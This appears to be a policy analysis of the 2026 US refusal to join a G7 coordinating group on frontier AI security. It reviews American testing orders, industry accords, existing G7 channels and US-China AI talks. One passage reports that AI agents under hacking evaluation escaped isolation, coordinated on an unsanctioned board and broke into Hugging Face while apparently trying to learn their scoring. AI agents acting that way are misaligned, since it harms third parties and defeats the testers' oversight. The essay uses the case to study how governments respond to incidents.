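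The government planned to review only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying code private, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, which summarises a news report based on four people familiar with the discussions. This leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models are harder to withdraw once somebody finds a problem, so allies might have wanted results on them more than on closed models.

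Formally, a developer can refuse a review, since the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or prior approval. But that clause limits only its own section, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic later the same month. On 25 June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to a limited rollout, though Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

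In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early users, which the companies had previously drawn up themselves. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary" and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That description fits the text of the order better than it fits the companies' experience. The government had only just let Anthropic put its two models back on the market, and few developers would feel free to turn down a review after that.

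### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred term for AI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

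The accord covers a wider range of risks than the June order, but the government does no testing under it. The companies do the testing, and the outside auditor assesses their controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions any promise to publish the audits or show them to other governments. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their word.

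Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, sixteen days before the G7's online meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). No one from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is a member.

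The Force's task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI and Americans benefit from it. It is also meant to talk to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. That list does not include foreign governments, and the tasks Trump announced do not include testing models. But Clayton and Michael come from the two parts of government to which the NSA belongs, so the Force could probably obtain the classified results.

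The legal basis of the Force is less clear. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump announced it in a social media post, saying it would build on the accord. The White House said in a statement reported on 8 November that he had since formally established it. A presidential task force cannot normally give itself powers that Congress has not granted, so to compel a developer to act, the Force would have to rely on the existing powers of its members' agencies or of another department.

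The fourth candidate, from the same White House statement, is a report on the risks of AI. Trump had commissioned it from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members come largely from outside government. The council does not normally test models, so its report would more likely assess existing evidence. It would not need developers' cooperation, except perhaps to provide information. The council has usually published its reports, so this is the only American evaluation that allies could reasonably expect to read in full.

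### Which evaluation fits the request best?

The company audits are the weakest candidate. The Americans are unlikely to have called work by private auditors, on terms the companies set, the government's own evaluation. The accord was also only three weeks old when the G7 met.

Testing by CAISI or under the June order fits the timing much better. In late September the White House wanted American testers to see new models before the British did. A month later, by Le Hénanff's account, it wanted American results before the G7 made any joint statement. Both requests put the American government first, and American negotiators may have applied the same rule to diplomacy as to testing.

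Testing of this kind has no natural end, because each new model needs another round and little can be inferred about it from the results for the last one. But someone who asks partners to wait for "results" usually means a piece of work that will be finished. The negotiators could have meant the tests of one particular model, but it is hard to see why a general text on cooperation should depend on those.

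The science advisers' report has an end point, and it deals with risk in general, as the French statement did. A government might well not want to approve a G7 text on the risks of AI while its own experts were still writing about them. But the public learned of the report only in November, and the White House statement doesn't give the date it was commissioned. If Trump ordered it after 20 October, his negotiators could have meant it only if they already knew it was coming.

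The evidence doesn't show which of these two evaluations the negotiators meant. The report is probably the better fit, because it is the only candidate whose results would clearly bear on whether to sign a general statement, but the evidence on timing favours the testing programme. The negotiators may also have meant nothing more definite than a review of policy.

The American side has done little to clear this up. The White House issued a statement in November after the Associated Press sent questions about CAISI, but did not answer them specifically. It promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people." The passages that ABC News quotes do not mention the G7.

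The known deadlines don't identify the evaluation either. Those in the June order had passed well before the October meeting. A separate order, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to send Congress proposed legislative language, according to Open Magazine. That period ended on 28 November, but the task was to update a legal definition and would not have given the allies any information about the safety of a model.

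### Was it reasonable to ask the others to wait?

The American request has a good practical justification. A common testing method is of little use if American developers will not supply their models for it, and they are more likely to cooperate with one procedure than with two with different requirements. If the G7 had agreed on a method in October and Washington had then chosen another, the members would have had to start again or accept conflicting methods.

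The American system was unsettled that month, which gave the administration a real reason to put off a promise to coordinate with six other governments. The review framework was less than three months old, CAISI had no permanent head, and the Force had existed for about two weeks. France wanted a group of senior officials from each country, and it is not obvious whom the United States would have sent. Clayton led the Force, but the NSA decided which models were dangerous enough for review, and the Treasury had a leading role under the June order. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also clashed with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

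Classification is another reason. Before promising to share what they know about a model, American officials have to decide which results they can release and to whom, and whether the developer's trade secrets need protection. The June order requires safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property when developers give access. A delay of a few months to settle these rules would not have been strange.

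The allies had nothing definite to wait for. The public accounts of the request include no named evaluation or date, and apart from the advisers' report, the most likely candidates are evaluations whose results Washington does not publish. The French government therefore could not have told whether an evaluation was still under way or the United States had refused.

The partners also had little reason to expect a settled system soon, given the administration's record over the previous six months. In May CAISI was signing agreements with developers. In June Trump gave the NSA the central role in assessing hacking ability, in September he relied on the companies to police themselves, and in October he put a new group in charge of coordination. Each step may have been sensible, but a partner that had agreed in June to wait until Washington settled its approach would still have been waiting in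 November.

Waiting also put the allies at a greater disadvantage after the White House's request in September. If American testers get a new model first, the British institute has less time with it before release, or perhaps none. Its government then depends more on American findings, while CAISI has stopped publishing and the NSA's work is secret. The trusted partners scheme could ease this, because a government with access to a model can run its own tests. However, The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes the purpose as building stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. Access on those terms might not include permission to study a model's dangers, or might come too late to do so.

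The case for waiting is fairly strong for an agreement on a shared testing method, and France would have lost little by allowing a few more months. It is much weaker for an agreement to exchange information about incidents, which other governments need quickly, whatever American evaluators later conclude about the model. The members could have agreed in October on whom to call about an incident and left the testing method until the Americans were ready.

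## Was the plan ill-defined, and would it have duplicated existing bodies?

The White House official complained that the plan was vague and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. These complaints are easier to check than the request to wait for an American evaluation, because they concern the plan itself and the bodies that already existed. But American negotiators probably saw drafts or heard explanations that remain private, so the proposal they rejected may have been more or less precise than the chair's statement of 20 October.

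### What the published text defines

Governments that set up a joint body usually decide its mandate, members, powers, staff, budget and output, and when it will meet. The passage on the high-level group, as 春夏冬 reports it from the Japanese translation, covers only the mandate and when the group would meet, and is vague about both.

The mandate is to make coordination between the G7's tracks easier, but it doesn't specify any tasks. Officials could fulfil it by reading each other's reports twice a year or by agreeing on a common response to a dangerous model.

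The group would meet when a serious and fast-moving development affects more than one track, though it could also meet at other times. The text sets no threshold for such a development and gives no one the job of deciding when it has been reached. The French government would probably have called the June shutdown of Anthropic's two models serious, while the US government, whose order led to it, might have called it a domestic security matter.

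The plan does not specify the group's members, powers, staff, budget or output. "High-level" suggests senior people, but that could mean ministers, heads of cybersecurity agencies or leaders' sherpas, who would hold very different meetings. It is also unclear whether the group would produce anything in writing, such as warnings or recommendations, or only talk.

Other public descriptions of the work add to the confusion. An American official following the talks that autumn could have heard about a coordinating group, a group to assess models and the Canadian "technology stability board" reported by BNN Bloomberg without learning whether they were the same body.

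### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 has founded a more precisely defined body before. At their Paris summit in July 1989, its leaders created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards that governments follow to combat money laundering. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites it as a model for AI because countries that ignored its standards risked being blacklisted in the financial markets.

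The leaders set up the task force in a short passage of their declaration. The task force was to review existing cooperation against money laundering through banks and consider what more governments could do to prevent it. The summit countries and other interested countries would take part. France would call the first meeting, and the task force would report by April 1990. It produced forty recommendations that month.

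That passage set out the task force's mandate, members, first meeting and output, but gave it no budget and no power over any country. The blacklist came only in 2000. A new G7 body can therefore start without a charter or enforcement power, as long as its founders say who will do what by when. France could have answered most of the complaint about vagueness by proposing in October 2026 that one senior official from each member meet by January and report by the summer on how to share information about incidents.

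The comparison is a little unfair to France. The 1989 passage recorded a decision, while the chair's statement only listed an option.

### The reply open to France

French officials could answer that governments normally agree to pursue a body before they define it, because a detailed draft before then mostly gives seven governments more to object to. The Hiroshima AI Process began this way in May 2023, when the leaders asked their ministers to set it up for discussions on generative AI and suggested some topics. The guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers followed that October, and the reporting framework began operating only in February 2025.

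The G7 declaration of 29 May 2026 is an even closer precedent. It includes a plan for the French presidency to start discussions on "building a scientific initiative gathering relevant stakeholders" to study the digital services that children use. The passage doesn't specify members, a timetable or a budget either. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the United States among the participants and describes the plan as agreed. By October the plan had grown into the French proposal for an international platform on the risks young people face online.

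Washington had therefore accepted talks about an undefined body less than five months before it refused the joint statement. But it had better reasons to want precise terms for the high-level group. Research on children's use of apps does not usually involve classified information or the trade secrets of frontier AI companies, and letting France start a discussion commits the other members to very little.

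No French official seems to have made this reply in public. Le Hénanff's Senate testimony of 4 November probably came before the official's comment appeared, and in Κουνέλη's account she does not defend the group's design. Five days later, France joined other governments and companies in signing a declaration that is more specific on several points. For instance, its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

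The plan was ill-defined as published, but that was a weak reason to stop negotiating, because a few more sentences could have fixed most of the problem. The American negotiators could have requested or drafted them, but there is no public sign that they did.

### The four G7 channels

The official called the extra bureaucracy "unnecessary", which most naturally means that other bodies already did the work. That claim can be tested. The Super Intelligence Force, which the official mentioned, is a domestic body, so it does not count as one of them. The table covers the four channels in the footnote to the chair's statement and three other arrangements the statement recommends using.

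| Body | Who takes part | American role | Does it test models? | Does it handle incidents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital and technology working group | Officials working for the digital ministers | Member, chair in 2027 | No | No |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies | Member, chair in 2027 | No | Shares information on threats |
| Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities | Co-chair | No | Yes, in finance |
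| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries | Member, chair in 2027 | No | Diplomatic side only |
| International Network | Government bodies that test AI | Founding member | Yes | No |
| OECD's AI work | Member countries | Member | No | Records public reports |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | 31 organisations | Backs it, and American developers report | No | No |

The digital and technology working group prepares the ministers' meetings and texts. Its 2026 agenda was crowded. Besides frontier models, the ministers' declaration covers small firms' use of AI, data centres' energy use, and the protection of children. In May the ministers also promised talks on comparing risk assessment methods. The group is the obvious place to hold them, so the G7 already had a place for part of what France wanted.

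The G7's cybersecurity working group is closer to frontier AI safety. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, hosted it in Paris on 27 May, two days before the ministers met. It exists to coordinate the members' cybersecurity authorities, including by sharing information, according to its declaration (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). One of its four priorities for the year was a shared understanding of the risks "from and to advanced artificial intelligence". The other three were telecommunications, small businesses, and the move to encryption that future quantum computers could not break.

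The group has also produced a practical document on AI, a list of the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI systems, which is an inventory of a system's components. Germany and Italy led the negotiation of the list. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation with such an inventory can quickly check whether its systems contain that component. The declaration does not mention testing models for dangerous abilities. It provides for only one more meeting for the year, in the autumn, though the agencies can contact each other between meetings.

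In their declaration, the G7 ministers acknowledged that the cybersecurity group's work had informed the digital track's discussions on AI. This supports the American objection, because it shows that information was already moving between two of the four channels without a high-level group. But it moved as finished papers, and officials dealing with an emergency would need it within hours.

The Cyber Expert Group has the most practice with emergencies. The US Treasury has led it jointly with the Bank of England, and in 2024 the group rehearsed the response to a large cyberattack on financial institutions across the G7. Its statement on AI encourages countries to monitor the technology, work with companies and researchers, and deal early with new cyber risks, according to the British government's summary (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). At Evian, the leaders asked the group to share more information.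 However, its remit covers only the financial sector, so it would have little role if a model helped someone attack a hospital.

G7 leaders created the Ise-Shima Cyber Group at their 2016 summit in Ise-Shima, Japan. Its diplomats discuss which rules states should follow in cyberspace and how to respond when a government breaks them.

Three of these four groups deal only with cybersecurity, and none of the four specialises in the other risks in the chair's statement, such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The G7 also leads a partnership against weapons of mass destruction, founded in 2002, which the footnote does not list. The United States is a major donor to it. A case involving a model and a dangerous pathogen would need people from this fifth group as well, which strengthens the argument for having someone connect the groups.

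### The International Network, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process

The International Network is the only body in the table that tests models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with the United States as its first chair. It took its present name a year later, when Britain became its coordinator. CAISI has represented the United States. In 2025 the members jointly tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, mainly to find out whether their methods gave comparable results. The G7 ministers said in May that they also wanted to improve comparability.

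A high-level group that assessed models itself would have repeated much of this work, probably with fewer specialists. But the Network cannot replace a coordinating group. Its founding members include Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which are outside the G7, so a G7 government might hesitate to send it sensitive findings. Germany and Italy were initially represented only through the EU. The Network also consists mostly of scientists and testers, who can report that a model is dangerous but cannot tell a bank or a power company how to respond.

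The OECD, of which the United States is a founding member, has a working party on AI governance that develops policy guidance and supports the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD also runs a public database of AI incidents and has published a common format for describing them. Both are useful for spotting patterns across many cases, but a government would learn little from the database in an emergency, because its entries come largely from published news reports.

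Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. By 2 October 2026, 31 were taking part under a revised version. 春夏冬 points out that seven participants were Japanese in both rounds, so all the net growth came from outside Japan. Sixty-nine countries and the EU belong to a "Friends Group" that supports the process.

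These figures show that the framework reaches well beyond the G7, but the reports are voluntary descriptions by the companies themselves. They help outsiders compare what developers say they do. They are no use for warning of new problems, because a company describes its general practices and can leave out recent failures. A questionnaire alone would not provide the quick response to new risks that Japan's minister wanted.

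The chair's statement argues that something beyond these bodies is needed because the G7 could play a "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of frontier models. This is a fair point about membership, since the G7 is smaller than the OECD and its governments are used to working together. But the statement does not explain why existing G7 channels could not play that role.

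### An illustration: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American company with French founders that runs a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. There have been other cases too. In a video title, CBS News called a hacking incident disclosed by Anthropic "the fourth of its kind".

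The case is a good test of the duplication argument because it doesn't fit neatly into any existing channel. The following discussion illustrates how governments could have shared information through those channels, not what they did.

The cybersecurity agencies would have been involved first. Companies and researchers in every G7 country use Hugging Face, and they would have needed to know whether the intruders had taken or changed anything. The agencies could have shared that information through the working group's contacts, or through the direct links that national cyber response teams already have. A new group would have added almost nothing to this part of the response.

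Financial authorities would have had a narrower concern. The Cyber Expert Group could have warned its members to check any bank services built on models from the platform. Foreign ministries would have needed to know that no government was behind the attack. An intrusion by hundreds of coordinated agents might have looked at first like the work of a hostile state, and the Ise-Shima group's diplomats could have lost days discussing how to respond to the wrong culprit. The correct explanation would have had to come from OpenAI, probably through American officials outside the foreign ministers' track.

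Testers had the most to learn from the incident, because the agents escaped during an evaluation, which is the kind of work that members of the International Network do. If OpenAI's method of isolating agents had failed, a government institute using a similar method needed to know before its next test. The Network was the right place for that warning, but it normally compares methods and has no established duty to alert finance or foreign ministries.

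The slower bodies would have contributed later. The OECD could have added the case to its database once the press had reported it. OpenAI could have described any change to its procedures in its next Hiroshima report. The latest set of those reports came out more than two months after the break-in.

A high-level group could have connected these conversations. In the first few days, senior officials could have established in one call that the attack came from a test gone wrong, that no state was responsible, and that other laboratories should check how they isolate their agents. Each official could then have told the relevant agencies at home. Governments would have received a consistent account sooner, along with any details that OpenAI was willing to give them but not the public.

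That gain has limits. METR published its investigation in August, so by then any government could read a detailed independent account. The group would also have depended on the United States for the important facts, because OpenAI is an American company. If Washington had kept quiet, the other six governments could only have compared what they had read or heard from the victim. OpenAI and Hugging Face have since signed the November declaration, which calls for quick results on incident reporting, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Companies can therefore provide information themselves, but a developer under investigation may be slow to volunteer it.

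### Would the bureaucracy have been unnecessary?

The answer depends on which version of the group the official had in mind. If the group was meant to assess models, the objection is strong. The International Network already tests models jointly, Britain and the United States have their own testing offices, and the G7 as a group has no testers, equipment or rules on secrecy.

The duplication objection is weaker against the published version of the plan, because none of the seven existing arrangements is responsible for connecting the others when a frontier model causes problems in several fields at once. The group would also have had no staff or budget, which makes the plan look ill-defined but means it would have added little bureaucracy.

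The best argument that the group would have duplicated existing bodies is that the leaders' sherpas already work across every track, and a sherpa can call six colleagues on the day something happens. Each government could also bring its own ministries together at home and then speak to the others through one person. The official did not make this argument, at least in the remarks reported. If it is right, a high-level group would be needed only for its members' expertise and their habit of discussing the subject together. Sherpas are generalists with a summit to prepare, and people who have never discussed a model's abilities may not know what to ask about one in a crisis.

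Even a small group would have created some work. 春夏冬 notes that Japan would have to get several ministries to agree on an arrangement before it could send anyone, because the four channels fall under different ministries. The American government would have faced the same problem, since its responsibility for AI is also divided. Preparing for such a group might have forced Washington to settle internal arguments that were still under way.

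On balance, the bureaucracy objection is weak against the group described in the chair's statement. The group's work would only partly overlap with existing work, and the members could have avoided most of the overlap by adding one sentence that barred the group from doing its own testing. They could also have tried the idea without creating a body, by giving the heads of the four channels a shared contact list and asking the sherpas to arrange a call when needed. The United States would have been well placed to keep this arrangement small, because it takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027.

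## Does the refusal fit American policy abroad, and what else might explain it?

The complaint about bureaucracy doesn't fit the published plan well, so the White House may have had unstated motives. The best public evidence of them is its behavior in other international talks on AI. In 2025 and 2026 the administration repeatedly opposed international bodies and rules for AI. But it also signed several texts on AI with other governments, and less than four weeks before the G7's October meeting it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

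### From the Paris summit to the G20

In February 2025 France hosted an AI summit in Paris, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. Sixty-one countries signed, including Canada, Japan, India and China, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. They pledged to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, but also open, inclusive and ethical, and they wanted stronger international coordination in AI governance and measures against monopolies. A government could dislike much of that list without objecting to safety tests.

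Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology law in his speech at the summit. According to PYMNTS, he argued that the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms imposed excessive costs, particularly on smaller firms. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that he also criticised "hand-wringing about safety". But Vance still called for international rules that would help AI develop.

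The Paris refusal is only a partial precedent. Britain also refused, and the Paris declaration covered nearly all the goals a government might have for AI. In October 2026, the United States was the only G7 member that Le Hénanff named as unwilling, and the G7 text was mostly about the security of frontier models.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration supported cooperation between "likeminded nations" but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'", according to Nextgov. The White House official repeated the charge of vagueness against France more than a year later. The G7 has its own code of conduct, from the Hiroshima AI Process, and Kraus notes that it covers subjects the administration dislikes, such as misinformation and diversity.

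Kratsios took a softer line with the G7's technology ministers in Montréal in December 2025. He asked them to avoid "undue regulatory burdens" but also told them that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation". Fox News reported that he thought the public would trust AI only if governments had frameworks to protect the public's interests. Two months later, in New Delhi, he "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The two speeches are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules.

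Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, made a similar distinction in June 2026. He said the administration was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies that try to govern, but that there was an active discussion about coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The French plan's information exchange would have covered cybersecurity threats, one of the areas under discussion, but its new group, even with no powers, could look like the beginning of a supranational body.

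In September 2026 the United States hosted the G20's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Their joint statement called on countries to avoid regulation that would hinder corporate innovation, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). The statement included the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, under which new rules should "address gaps rather than duplicating existing protections". The principles therefore leave room for regulation where existing law falls short.

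The other six G7 countries belong to the G20, so an American negotiator could have told them in October that they had just endorsed a principle against duplication. They would have replied that the principle applies to regulation, and that the high-level group would not have regulated anyone.

### Texts that Washington did sign

The refusal fits this record well, but the United States was not hostile to cooperation in general. In May it had approved the G7 ministers' declaration, including its passage on misuse and its promise of talks on risk assessment.

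The United States also runs its own international technology group. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and other things AI depends on. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI at the group's second summit, in June 2026. Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica at that meeting. In July the White House sent an adviser to the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth.

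The administration will sign multilateral AI texts, most readily when it hosts and the subject is growth. The May declaration is the exception, since France led the negotiations and the text dealt partly with the dangers of AI.

### The dialogue with China

The agreement with China is harder to reconcile with the refusal, because it deals with risks and incidents, as the French plan did.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, that the two governments would discuss "guardrails" for AI. He explained that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced industry, according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. Euronews' *Les États-Unis et la Chine veulent instaurer un "dialogue IA"* (2026) reported that economic officials from both sides discussed a communication channel on 20 September. Xi then made a state visit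 to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

The two governments announced the results in separate texts, which ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes together. They agreed on two things:

- a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next session due in November
- a bilateral communication channel for incidents

The texts are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House as saying that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government's English text uses "AI" throughout, as does the report by the state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Since the two governments differed even on the name, outsiders should be careful about assuming that they share an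 understanding of harder points.

Most of the practical terms were missing. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese statement was one page long and "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Brookings lists more open questions: who takes part, how to treat open models, whether China gets access to American ones, how the talks relate to American limits on chip exports, and whether other countries might join later.

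Whether AI talks between governments achieve anything can depend on who attends. The Biden administration met with China on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*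 (2026). "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes", he said. He added that the technology should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026).

That would go further than President Biden's understanding with Xi, which covered nuclear decisions. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike or only by setting the rules in advance, and nobody has said which actions count as major.

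This history weakens one of the White House's stated objections, that the French plan was ill-defined. In September the administration accepted an incident channel with no threshold for using it and no list of what to report. In November, by Bessent's account, the president agreed to a limit on the use of force that neither government has explained. The same criticism applies to both, which suggests that vagueness alone would not have stopped the White House from agreeing to something it wanted.

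Washington could reasonably defend treating rivals and allies differently. Rivals need a crisis line because they distrust each other and might mistake an accident for an attack. Allies already have many ways to talk, so a new one adds less. A promise to exchange views with China also didn't involve American developers, whereas the French text discussed measures they might take before releasing a model.

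### Dislike of anything that could lead to regulation

Kraus predicted this kind of refusal in August 2025, arguing that the administration was likely to resist AI talks with "regulatory undertones" because it would see them as another possible foreign constraint on American companies. His evidence was mostly about European technology law. Trump had called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation" and had threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes. When the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI, it told the office to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Kraus also thinks some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy, which might make them suspicious of any text on AI risk.

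He wrote more than a year before the October meeting, so he cannot have fitted the theory to the event. Later evidence also supports him. French officials said in May that the Americans would not discuss regulating "industry players". At Evian, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. American negotiators who remembered that speech could easily have seen the high-level group as a first step toward such regulation. They might also have worried that European regulators would use the group's findings against American companies, though that is an inference, and no American official is on record as saying so.

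But the published plan gave the group no power over any company, and the United States had accepted similar language about risk in May. France was also an unlikely advocate of strict rules, since it had joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 in opposing EU regulation of general-purpose models. Kraus suggests it did so partly to protect the French developer Mistral.

The administration accepts some government control of AI but seems to dislike standing rules, above all rules in which foreign governments have a say. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a White House that opposes AI regulation but shapes the industry through "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". The order on Anthropic's models was more drastic than anything France proposed.

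This explanation probably underlies the complaint about bureaucracy, because people who expect a committee to produce regulation will find even a small committee unnecessary. It is less consistent with the request to wait, since no test result would make foreign regulation more welcome.

### Keeping control over access to American models

The June order showed the allies that Washington could cut them off from a model overnight. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE told the Associated Press that it left other countries in "an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Carney said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

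In an analysis of the trusted partners scheme, Al Majalla argues that Washington does not want to open its advanced models to everyone but cannot entirely shut out its allies. Applying this argument to the high-level group is an inference, but a plausible one, because the allies kept raising safety and access together. In a single appeal at Evian, Macron called for joint regulation and asked the United States to share its most advanced AI. Lehane of OpenAI also presented common standards as a way for countries to keep their access. If American officials expected talks on safety to turn into demands for access, they had a motive to avoid creating a permanent forum for such talks.

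The group might also have made American decisions easier to challenge. If it had existed in June, the other governments could have used it to dispute whether the danger justified cutting off hospitals and power companies abroad. Washington could still have ignored them, but it would have had to give some reasons. In September the White House asked developers to let American testers see new models before the British institute did, which suggests that officials cared about which government learned about them first.

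The chair's statement did not entitle any government to access a model, so the United States could have joined the group and still refused every request. The administration also wants foreigners to buy American AI, but keeping allies uninformed encourages them to look elsewhere. Carney responded to the June order by calling on Canada to "build out and diversify".

Of the unstated motives, a wish to control who gets a model is the easiest to reconcile with the request to wait. If American evaluators finish first, Washington can decide who gets a model before anyone else has evidence to challenge its decision. This motive would explain the request and has little to do with bureaucracy.

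### A preference for bilateral deals

Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) before the Evian summit that G7 pledges on a more inclusive approach to AI were unlikely to interest Washington. She said the United States and China were the two leading powers, so the other G7 economies had little room to play "a driving role". Her comment was about help for developing countries, but her reasoning also applies to safety. Kraus adds that Trump has long distrusted multilateral agreements and withdrew from several in his first term.

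The timing supports this view. In the weeks when Le Hénanff was seeking American support for a plan for allies to exchange information on incidents, Bessent negotiated a similar exchange with Beijing. He gave Beijing, a rival, something close to what Washington then declined to promise Canada and Japan in writing.

However, China may be a special case. It has the only AI industry that comes close to the American one, and a military that might use it against the United States. Earlier administrations also held direct talks with rivals about dangerous weapons while they worked through alliances on other matters. If the White House preferred bilateral deals in general, it would probably have offered them to France, Germany or Japan in place of the group, and there is no public sign that it did so in October. Pax Silica and the Carolina Principles also count against this theory, since each involved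 a large group of countries.

The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that the administration avoids multilateral arrangements it did not design. This explanation competes with the charge that the plan was ill-defined, because a clearer mandate would not have changed the fact that France designed it. It is more consistent with the official's mention of the Super Intelligence Force, an American alternative.

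### Division within the administration

American officials gave conflicting signals about AI throughout 2026. In May a White House economic adviser compared a possible review of new models to the testing of prescription drugs. A day later a senior official told Politico that "one or two people" were very intent on regulation but were "the minority of the bunch", according to Simple News Channel's repost of the article, *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). The official was taking one side of the argument and may have understated support for the other.

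The contradiction was sharpest in September, when the president publicly rejected guardrails while his own officials discussed them with China. Gold described the White House as "lonely" in insisting that AI development accelerate without government ground rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that American and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue under Trump.

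The Asia Society makes a related argument about the talks with China in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It says fragmented bureaucracies help explain why political will often fails to produce working cooperation. It argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, an endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". The United States had the same problem in the G7 because several offices shared responsibility for testing.

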